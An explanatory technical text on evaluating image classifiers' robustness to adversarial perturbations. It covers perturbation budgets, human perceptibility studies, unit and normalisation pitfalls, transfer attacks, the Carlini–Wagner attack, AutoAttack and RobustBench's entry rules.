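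Two perturbations that use the same budget can look quite different, because a norm limits the amount of change but not its arrangement. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the budget fixed under the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and added a cap on the change to any single entry. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The typical largest change fell by 80%, and the change was spread over nearly three times as many entries.

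### What people notice

Researchers often call changes within the usual budgets imperceptible. Tests with viewers support this for some images and attacks but not for others.

The largest test is in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). Each of 330 people judged 50 bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a mix of originals and versions attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They spotted the alteration in over 80% of the images attacked at 8/255 and in more than half of those attacked at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget. They did poorly at the two smaller budgets, which suggests that they were not calling every image altered. Seeing an example of the 8/255 noise beforehand probably helped them.

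Viewers in two other studies did worse. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests noise that people can add to photos of their faces to keep image generators from imitating them. Twenty-six volunteers saw each original beside its altered version and could pick either one or say the two were the same. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that process both pictures and text. Its viewers knew to look for noise but flagged only 27.4% of the attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

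Attacks with the same budget can differ in how noticeably they alter an image. Ten people looked at images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the half that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack but only about 30% from each of two other attacks.

The medium also affects which changes people notice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) treats changes to ballot images as imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. But when six US election-security experts examined physical ballots for *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, a majority accepted budgets of 16/255 in L-infinity and 2 in L2 as imperceptible. Printing may have hidden some of the noise.

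Researchers also measure visibility with software. LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to two images, and SSIM compares their local structure. Identical images score 0 on LPIPS and 1 on SSIM. In *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the averages are:

| L-infinity budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
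| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS, a perceptual distance, of 0.067 for its attacks at 8/255. Saving the same picture as a high-quality JPEG gives 0.006, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it gives 0.074, so by this measure the attack alters a picture about as much as the slight crop does. The crop can still be very large in L-infinity distance, because moving a sharp edge by two pixels may change a pixel value by almost 1. A small distance budget therefore rules out some changes that hardly anyone would notice and allows some that most viewers can spot.

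### When a permitted change alters the right answer

For robust accuracy, whether the original label still fits matters more than whether people notice the noise. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network was 74% accurate under AutoAttack, and they showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that people would label about 90% of the attacked test images correctly. They attribute the remaining errors to images that no longer fit their original label, such as a horse that viewers no longer called a horse.

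If the estimate is right, changes within the 8/255 budget can alter what people see in about one image in ten, so a classifier that labeled images exactly as people do would score about 90%. A score of 74% would then be about 16 points below human performance, rather than 26.

How often labels change also depends on which network the evaluator attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and others, who found that adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network was first made robust, and that small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs were enough to fool people. Images made against ordinary networks have also fooled people, but only when people had limited time to look. A budget that preserves labels when the target is an undefended network can therefore change them when the target is well defended.

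At large budgets no classifier can do well. Carlini and colleagues note that noise with an L-infinity norm of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, although people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, since pixel values range from 0 to 1 and are never more than 0.5 from the middle. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That accuracy is impossible against a competent attacker, and it was measured only against FGSM.

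For L2, the distances between images impose a similar limit. Carlini and colleagues report that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. For at least half of the digits, the pixel-by-pixel average of the two images is therefore less than 4.5 from both. The classifier can give this average only one label, so at a budget of 4.5 it must fail on at least one image of each such pair. Mądry and colleagues reported quite good accuracy at this budget, so an evaluator should suspect that PGD missed some of the adversarial images.

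### Do small norms describe real attackers?

Critics object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a small norm. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or write over it, and a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixel values by a large amount. Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm-bounded setting is "highly limited" and does not match real threats perfectly. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in use.

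The budget can also be too large. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* argues that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks, especially when a human operator checks the images. But an attacker doesn't need to hide the change if nobody looks at the images.

The usual reply is that robustness to small-norm changes is a minimum requirement that anyone can test. The limit is precise, so two evaluators can check the same claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier robust to small changes may not be robust to realistic attacks, but that one not robust to small changes will almost certainly not be robust to realistic attacks either. Croce and colleagues also call small-norm robustness "necessary but not sufficient".

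This reply is most convincing when the attacker can submit a digital file and so make any change within the budget. It is less convincing when the attacker has only a printer or a sticker and cannot set each pixel's value, because a classifier might fail the small-norm test and still withstand that attacker. For a defense claimed to be generally robust, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing with rotated and shifted images, common forms of image damage, and random noise.

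### Unit errors

Two results may appear to share a budget when they do not, most often because they use different brightness scales. Mądry and colleagues use the 0–1 scale for MNIST but the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10. In Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a collection of trained networks, one file name contains "l2_eps0.01" and another "linf_eps4.0". The 4.0 must be on the 0–255 scale, since a budget of 4 on the 0–1 scale would allow any image. L2 budgets also change with the scale, so 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is 127.5 on the 0–255 scale.

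If an evaluator passes a budget of 8 to an attack that expects pixel values on the 0–1 scale, the attacker can replace the whole image and accuracy collapses, so the mistake is easy to spot. Passing 8/255 to an attack that expects the 0–255 scale makes the budget 255 times too small. Robust accuracy is then close to clean accuracy, so the mistake looks like a successful defense.

Normalisation causes a subtler error. Many networks first subtract a mean from each entry and divide by a standard deviation σ, so a change of δ to the image becomes δ/σ. An attack that applies its budget ε to the normalised values therefore changes the image itself by at most σε. With σ = 0.25, a nominal budget of 8/255 is only 2/255 on the image. If each colour has its own σ, the error differs by colour and also distorts the L2 region. Clipping the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 is also wrong, because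 with a mean of 0.5 and σ = 0.25, valid values run from −2 to 2. Treating normalisation as the network's first layer and attacking the image before it avoids these errors. Shirian and colleagues state that they define all their limits on the raw 0–1 image, and every evaluator should include a similar statement.

Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. RobustBench marks seven CIFAR-10 entries that use the rounded value. The MadryLab network for CIFAR-10 loses about 4 points of accuracy per 1/255, so the rounding raises its measured accuracy by only about 0.4 points. That could still affect the order of the entries ranked 63 to 67, which are all within half a point of each other, since three of the five use 0.031. The rounding matters more if the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels, because a budget of 0.031 then allows a change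 of only seven levels instead of eight.

Budgets can also differ between rows of the same table. Lindqvist, for example, lists PGD at L-infinity 4/255 and Square Attack at 0.05. The second budget is more than three times the first, which is easy to miss because one is a fraction and the other a decimal.

Finally, the effect of an L2 budget depends on image resolution. Spread evenly across all entries, a budget of 3.0 allows a change of about 2/255 per entry at 224 by 224 pixels, 1.5/255 at 299 by 299 and nearly 14/255 at 32 by 32. To keep the change per entry constant, the L2 budget has to grow in proportion to the image's side length. CIFAR-10's budget of 0.5 for 32 by 32 images would correspond to 3.5 at 224 by 224, slightly more than the usual 3.0.

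An L-infinity budget applies to each entry separately, so Croce and colleagues use 4/255 on ImageNet at every resolution. They acknowledge that attacks at different resolutions are still not fully comparable, because a larger input gives the attacker more entries to change. They treat resolution as part of the classifier's design, so a table should give the input size beside the budget.

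## Testing against an attacker unaware of the defense

With the attacker, norm and budget settled, an evaluator can run the cheapest test first. A zero-knowledge attack ignores the defense, so the evaluator can make the attack images before switching it on:

1. Run a strong iterative attack on the undefended model for every test image.
2. Save the altered images, reload them, and check that they stay within the budget and still fool the undefended model.
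3. Pass them through the complete defended system.
4. Count the correct labels. For a detector, also count how many attacked images it flags and how many unaltered ones it flags by mistake.

The check in step 2 keeps the defense from being credited for the attack's own failures. If the attack fooled the undefended model on only 700 of 1,000 images, the defended model will probably classify the other 300 correctly whatever the defense does. Reloading matters because saving an image rounds its pixel values, which can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner could fool an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, so they rounded every image before scoring it. When rounding made an attack fail, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again.

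Passing this test shows that the defense protects against reused images made for the undefended model, but not that it would stop an attacker who adapts to the defense. The result may not hold even for every unaware attacker, because it depends heavily on how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes each image.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and makes the loss as large as it can. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack works the other way round: it fixes a wrong label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it. For an original image x, it searches for the image x′ that minimises

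‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The first term is the squared L2 length of the perturbation. The loss ℓ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. The constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance, and κ (kappa) is the confidence parameter.

In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and −1. If the target is "dog", the loss is 2 − 1 = 1. If the attack moves the first two logits to 1.4 and 1.6, the difference becomes −0.2. With κ = 0, the loss stops at 0, so the attack can then lower its total only by shrinking the perturbation, and it settles where "dog" barely leads. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until "dog" leads by 5, which takes a larger perturbation but makes its softmax probability e⁵, or about 148, times that of the runner-up.

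The label never changes if c is too small, because the distance term dominates, while too large a c gives the wrong label so much weight that the image ends up further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that changes the label. In their comparison of loss functions, they try 20 values of c and run 10,000 gradient steps for each.

The attack uses logits because a single weight c on the loss has to work along the whole path from the original image to the adversarial one. Logits change roughly linearly along that path, but probabilities are almost flat near the original and steep near the boundary. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one, so a c that suited one end was off by a factor of about half a million at the other.

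The attack keeps pixel values valid by writing each entry of x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w. It sets no fixed limit on the length of the perturbation, so an evaluator with an L2 budget of ε counts it as successful on every image where it found a perturbation no longer than ε.

The confidence parameter κ matters whenever an image has to fool a model other than the one it was made for. With κ = 0, the image lies just across the undefended model's boundary, and the defended model's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. Carlini and Wagner saw this with a defense that blurs each image by averaging 3-by-3 blocks of pixels. Blurring restored the correct label for 80% of low-confidence images, and the perturbations had to be about three times as large for images to stay misclassified after blurring.

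Higher confidence also helped against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. That defense had cut earlier attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%, but high-confidence images made on an undefended network fooled it. *foolbox*, a common attack library, sets the confidence κ to zero by default, which makes any defense that shifts the boundary a little look stronger than it is. An evaluator should try several values of κ and count an image as robust only if the defended network correctly classifies every version within the budget.

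### Ten detectors against an unaware attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against a strong attack, and six did significantly worse than previously believed, even though the attacker did nothing to evade detection. The table gives the percentage of attacked images caught and, where the paper reports them, false alarms on natural images.

| What the detector uses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
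| An extra output class for attacked images | 98.5% | 70% at 40% false alarms |
| A separate network that sorts natural from attacked images | 98% | 70% at 40% false alarms |
| A network reading the classifier's inner layers | Not tested | 81% at 28% false alarms |
| Directions in which natural images hardly vary | Detects the attack | No detectable difference |
| A compressed version of the image | No zero-knowledge result | Not tested |
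| Statistics of the inner layers (first stage of several) | 62% at 37% false alarms | 56% at 40% false alarms |
| A statistical test on whole sets of images | Fails with 100 images | Fails with 10,000 images |
| Likeness to training images in the last hidden layer | Detects the attack | Does not detect it |
| Disagreement between random versions of the network | 75% | 95% |
| Blurring | Corrects 80% at low confidence | No result given |

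Grosse and colleagues proposed the extra output class. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the attacked images and labelled half of the rest correctly. It looks excellent by this test alone, but an attack designed for it succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10, for which its designers had claimed nothing, it caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of natural images. Flagging 40% of all images at random would catch 40% of the attacks. If 100 images in 10,000 are attacked, the real detector raises 70 correct alarms and 3,960 false ones. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would make this weakness clear.

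The detector that looks for unusual directions worked on MNIST largely because of a quirk of the dataset. The border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always exactly zero, and the attack made them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 images have no such empty border, and the detector found no difference between the original and adversarial ones.

### Why almost any defense survives a single-step attack

Many of these detectors looked strong because their designers tested them on weak attacks. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them, the detector that uses the network's inner layers detected 99% of images from FGSM, the single-step attack, and from JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time. The detector based on random versions of the network detected 96% of images from these attacks on MNIST, with under 1% false alarms, but 75% of images from the stronger attack.

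FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and moves every entry by the full budget. It therefore can't adjust if the gradient changes along the way, and it doesn't check whether the label has changed. Its designers wanted a fast attack that would show how nearly linear neural networks are, not one that would find the closest adversarial image. The perturbation is also unusually regular, because every entry moves by the same amount unless it reaches the end of the brightness scale. A detector trained on such images can probably learn that pattern without learning anything about adversarial images in general.

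### Random noise and the size of the attack

Some defenses alter every incoming image slightly to try to counteract the attacker's changes. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared Gaussian noise, uniform noise, fewer colour levels, and two kinds of compression. They attacked undefended networks with 40-step PGD and a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack, both tuned to find the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

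The defenses raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, not far below the clean accuracies of 93.56% and 76.13%. The amount of distortion mattered much more than its type, and all the methods did about equally well once Dziedzic and Krishnan had tuned their strength.

Dziedzic and Krishnan explain this with what they call a recovery window, the range of noise levels that restore the correct label. As more noise is added to an adversarial image, the label is wrong at first, then correct, and finally arbitrary once the noise swamps the picture. The window is wide when the adversarial image is very close to the original. It narrows and eventually disappears as the attacker's perturbation grows, though they say the images still look unaltered.

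An unaware attacker could therefore beat these defenses just by making a larger change. The 85% was measured against attacks that stop at the smallest successful perturbation. A table should not list it as robust accuracy at a given budget, because the attacks used little of that budget.

Dziedzic and Krishnan then tested an attacker who knows only that the defender alters the input, not how. This attacker guesses that the defender adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, and designs the images to survive that. On CIFAR-10, these images cut accuracy to 3% for one compression method, to between 23% and 25% for the other compression method, colour reduction and Gaussian noise, to 39% for uniform noise, and to 47% for Laplace noise itself. The results depended on the attacker's guess, as images designed against the weakest compression method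 left accuracy at 79% to 83% for the other defenses.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% when the attacker had full knowledge and enough computation. In a separate experiment, one compression defense kept up to 50% accuracy against an unaware attacker at an L2 distance of 0.4, but accuracy fell to 0% once the attacker could compute gradients through the compression. Networks trained with the noise in place were more robust.

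### Attacking a substitute

Carlini and Wagner simulated a limited-knowledge attacker, who lacks the defense's trained parameters, by splitting the MNIST training set in half and training one defended model on each half. They attacked the first model with full access, then tested the resulting images on the second. Against the method of Grosse and colleagues, 98% of the attacks succeeded, with a mean L2 distance of 5.3.

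That success rate means little by itself because an L2 distance of 5.3 is very large for MNIST, where an image can lie halfway between two digits at a distance of 4.5. With two undefended models trained on the same halves, the attack also succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.1. When the target model's parameters were secret, the attack therefore needed about 4% more distance against the defended model than against an undefended one.

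In the same procedure, using high-confidence instead of low-confidence images against the detector that uses inner layers raised the transfer rate between the two versions from 84% to 98%, with perturbations 28% larger. The attacker may also need very little data. Against the detector based on similarity to training images, an attack using 5% of the training set worked as well as one with full knowledge.

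### Nine defenses without access to their parameters

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) ran substitute attacks on nine defenses, most of them from leading conferences. They used six attack methods, each in a targeted and an untargeted version, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.05, or about 12.8/255, well above the usual 8/255.

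They compared two attackers. The first trains an undefended network on the original training data and creates its attack images against that network, so every defense is tested on the same images. This attacker resembles the zero-knowledge one but has to train the undefended model itself. The second sends the training images to the defended system, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute network on those images and labels.

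The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under the untargeted momentum attack, which is similar to PGD but carries part of each step into the next. Mahmood and colleagues report each defense's gain in accuracy over the undefended network, so each figure here is that gain plus the undefended network's accuracy.

| Defense | Clean | Attack without queries | Attack with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
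| BUZz-8: several networks must agree | 75.7% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| Odds: tests how noise shifts the logits | 71.4% | 61.7% | 57.8% |
| BaRT-4: random image transformations | 75.1% | 44.5% | 44.3% |
| Feature distillation: modified JPEG compression | 71.3% | 39.4% | 39.7% |
| ComDefend: compression by a neural network | 88.5% | 36.4% | 34.3% |
| DistC: combines outputs for resized copies | 83.2% | 40.0% | 24.9% |
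| ECOC: error-correcting codes as labels | 89.1% | 38.1% | 22.9% |
| ADP: networks trained to differ | 94.3% | 38.5% | 14.7% |
| k-WTA: keeps only the largest activations | 87.5% | 38.5% | 13.5% |

Seven of the nine defenses gave little protection against an attacker who had never seen them, scoring within about six points of the undefended network. When the attacker could also query the system, those seven gained less than 25 points over the undefended network, and four of them did worse than it. The two exceptions, BUZz and Odds, gained more but lowered clean accuracy by 17 and 21 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the exceptions were BUZz and BaRT, and Odds gained almost nothing.

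BUZz-8 scores higher under attack than on clean images, which is impossible for robust accuracy as usually defined. The score is probably higher because flagging an attacked image counts as a success, while flagging a clean one counts as an error. BUZz-8 also did slightly better against the attacker who could query it. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that this attacker gets less training data because flagged images come back without a class label.

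The choice of attack could have reversed the conclusion. Untargeted Carlini–Wagner images made on the substitute left the undefended CIFAR-10 network 92.3% accurate, probably because that attack stops at the smallest change that fools the substitute. A defense that did nothing would score above 90% if tested only on those images. Targeting a chosen label also weakened transfer. The momentum attack left the network 85.3% accurate when targeted and 38.4% accurate when untargeted. Single-step images, which are easy to detect, transferred about as well as PGD images, leaving accuracy at 44.3% and 45.5% respectively.

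The attack is also stronger when the attacker has more data to train the substitute. With 1% of the training set, the momentum attack with queries left the undefended network with 79.3% accuracy, compared with 25.9% when the attacker had the full set. An evaluator who wants a demanding test should give the attacker the full set.

### Choosing which model to attack

Recent work suggests that undefended networks, the usual source of transferred images, are poorly suited to testing well-defended models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measures nine transfer attacks across 181 models, using L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The defended models come from RobustBench. The accuracies below are averaged over all nine attacks, and the last column gives the range for three defended substitutes.

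| Model under test | No attack | Images from undefended models | Images from a defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.0% | 22.6% | 71.8–79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 87.7% | 85.2% | 78.7–80.6% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 75.8% | 42.6% | 67.6–70.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 71.7% | 70.0% | 67.3–68.3% |

Adversarial images made using undefended networks lower the defended CIFAR-10 models' accuracy by only 2.5 points. Attacks run directly on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at the same perturbation budget reduce accuracy to about 53% on average, so the zero-knowledge test overstates their robustness by about 30 points. The test also can't distinguish good defenses of this kind from mediocre ones, since nearly all of them pass.

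Using a defended substitute makes the test harder, though still much weaker than a direct attack. The best attack lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 points with an undefended substitute and by 17.2 points with a defended one. The evaluator does not need an especially robust substitute, because a substitute's robustness did not reliably predict how well its images transferred.

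Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, go further, concluding that adversarially trained models produce more transferable images in general. The averages above support this only when the model under test is defended. Against undefended models, images from undefended networks were far more effective. Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) notes that the field had no standard benchmark for transfer attacks and proposes one. For now, two transfer results are comparable only if they share the same substitute model, training data for that model, attack and perturbation limit.

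## Running the standard attack suite

Images made to fool an undefended model rarely fool one with a good defense, so the next step is to attack the defended model directly. Most evaluators use AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks from Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. The evaluator supplies the model, the images, the norm and the budget, and leaves every other setting at its default.

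Croce and Hein wanted a fixed procedure because even researchers who tried to follow published advice on testing defenses could make mistakes. They blamed PGD's fixed step size, its cross-entropy loss, and the habit of running only one kind of attack.

AutoAttack uses the defended model's weights and gradients, but it is not tailored to any particular defense. Its result is therefore only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a perfect-knowledge attacker. Stronger attacks lower that bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point for many defenses, but a tailored attack lowered it by 29 points for one recent defense.

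### Auto-PGD and its step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps cross the allowed region quickly but overshoot, while small ones can refine a good position but may never reach one. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD's loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so a high step count is poor evidence of a strong attack.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of an L-infinity region, and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves its step if either of these is true:

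- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint and has found no higher loss since.

At a budget of 8/255, for example, the first step is 16/255. The attack keeps that step size if the loss rises in 17 of the first 22 steps (77%), but halves it to 8/255 if the loss rises in only 15 (68%). After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which keeps the early, large steps from swinging back and forth.

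Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same number of steps and restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average accuracy was only slightly lower under Auto-PGD, at 54.00%, than under the version of PGD that most often did best, at 54.84%. Switching Auto-PGD to a different loss made a much larger improvement, lowering the average to 48.53%.

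### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient depends on how confident the network is. Write p for the softmax probabilities, z for the logits and y for the correct class. The gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

As p_y approaches 1, every term shrinks towards zero. Suppose the defender multiplies all logits by 200. Each image keeps the label it had before, so the network's true robust accuracy is unchanged. But with the earlier logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and truck, the probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that networks normally use. The computer stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD no longer changes the image.

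A published CIFAR-10 defense with 81.30% clean accuracy similarly looked almost fully robust to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which left 79.67% accuracy. With the other loss, accuracy fell to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

A better step-size rule does not solve this problem. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, PGD, Auto-PGD and a momentum attack, all using cross-entropy loss, failed to reduce one type of network to 0% accuracy even at a budget of 255/255. That budget allows any image, yet the momentum attack left one network 16% accurate. Every evaluator can run this check, and any accuracy above zero means the attack is broken.

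The replacement is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 2, 1 and −1, where the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or −1/3. Multiplying the logits by 200 gives −200/600, which is again −1/3. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because it depends only on differences between logits. If the attack moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1, the loss becomes 0.2/2.6, or about 0.08, which is positive because the predicted label is now wrong; the loss is never positive when the prediction is correct.

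Carlini and Wagner's loss also uses a difference of logits, but without DLR's division, so it still depends on the logits' scale. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested, attacks using this loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points less.

AutoAttack runs a targeted version of DLR against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting can make the attack much stronger. On one CIFAR-10 defense, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted loss and 35.93% under the targeted one. The untargeted formula needs at least three classes and the targeted one four, so evaluating a two-class model requires a different loss.

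### FAB and Square

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the closest adversarial image, much as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. At each step, it uses the gradients of the logits to compute a flat approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target class, then moves toward a nearby point on it. AutoAttack counts a success if the image FAB finds is within the budget. FAB can work where attacks that use cross-entropy loss fail, because it never passes the logits through softmax.

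Square, the gradient-free attack, changes square patches of the image at random, reads the model's output scores, and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Useless gradients do not affect it, but on most CIFAR-10 models it finds fewer adversarial images than the gradient attacks do. On MNIST, Square was the best or tied for best of the four attacks on all nine models tested.

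### One worst case per image

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones, and reports the share still classified correctly after the last attack. The table gives this share as a percentage for five CIFAR-10 defenses, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 or the rounded value 0.031.

| Defense | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
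|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Control of the network's level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| A replacement for the softmax loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Training that shapes the input gradients | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
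| k-WTA: keeps only the largest activations | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the k-WTA network, FAB did not change any labels, while Square was more effective than any gradient attack. About 2% of the images were classified correctly under Square but misclassified under another attack, so the combined accuracy is lower than the accuracy under any single attack. Averaging the four accuracies would give 43%, more than twice the combined accuracy. Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, list this kind of averaging among the flaws of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

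No attack in the set is reliable enough to use alone. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most reliable, staying within 12 points of the best attack on every model. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the other model, it was 0.03 points higher, and the original paper had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

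The corrections also changed the ranking. The highest accuracy claimed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 68.7%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. Mądry and colleagues' network, already two years old, was well ahead at 44.04%. All 13 large corrections were for L-infinity defenses. The six L2 models lost only 0.09 to 6.79 points.

AutoAttack can give a tight upper bound on robust accuracy. One MNIST model kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, and a verifier had proved that its true robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, so no attack at that budget could lower the figure by more than 0.64 points.

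Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defenses, so it has to exclude those that the suite cannot judge reliably. Croce and colleagues set three conditions for entry:

- **Usable gradients.** The gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. Rounding the input to a few levels, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. That leaves only gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or attacks written for the particular defense.
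- **No randomness.** The same image must always produce the same output. Random outputs make gradient estimates noisy, and the label can change from run to run, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
- **No optimisation loop at test time.** Some defenses solve a small optimisation problem for each image before labelling it. Computing gradients through that loop is very expensive or impossible, so evaluators usually have to combine losses by hand.

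Croce and colleagues argue that defenses which break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and intend to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test.

An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. They temporarily accept results without the network but mark them as unverified.

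Anyone can submit an attack stronger than AutoAttack to RobustBench, including one designed for a single defense. The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's result next to the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. The RobustBench website calls standardized and tailored tests "complementary", because tailored attacks take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition".

The k-WTA network shows why these corrections are necessary. It met all three conditions, but Square lowered its accuracy more than the gradient attacks did, which is a known sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues gave Square 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

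### Training runs that mask gradients by chance

Ordinary adversarial training can also produce masked gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a popular variant that trains the network to label clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for their attacked versions. A weight, β, sets the importance of the second goal. They trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs gave these accuracies at 8/255:

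| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 21.28% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 18.85% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

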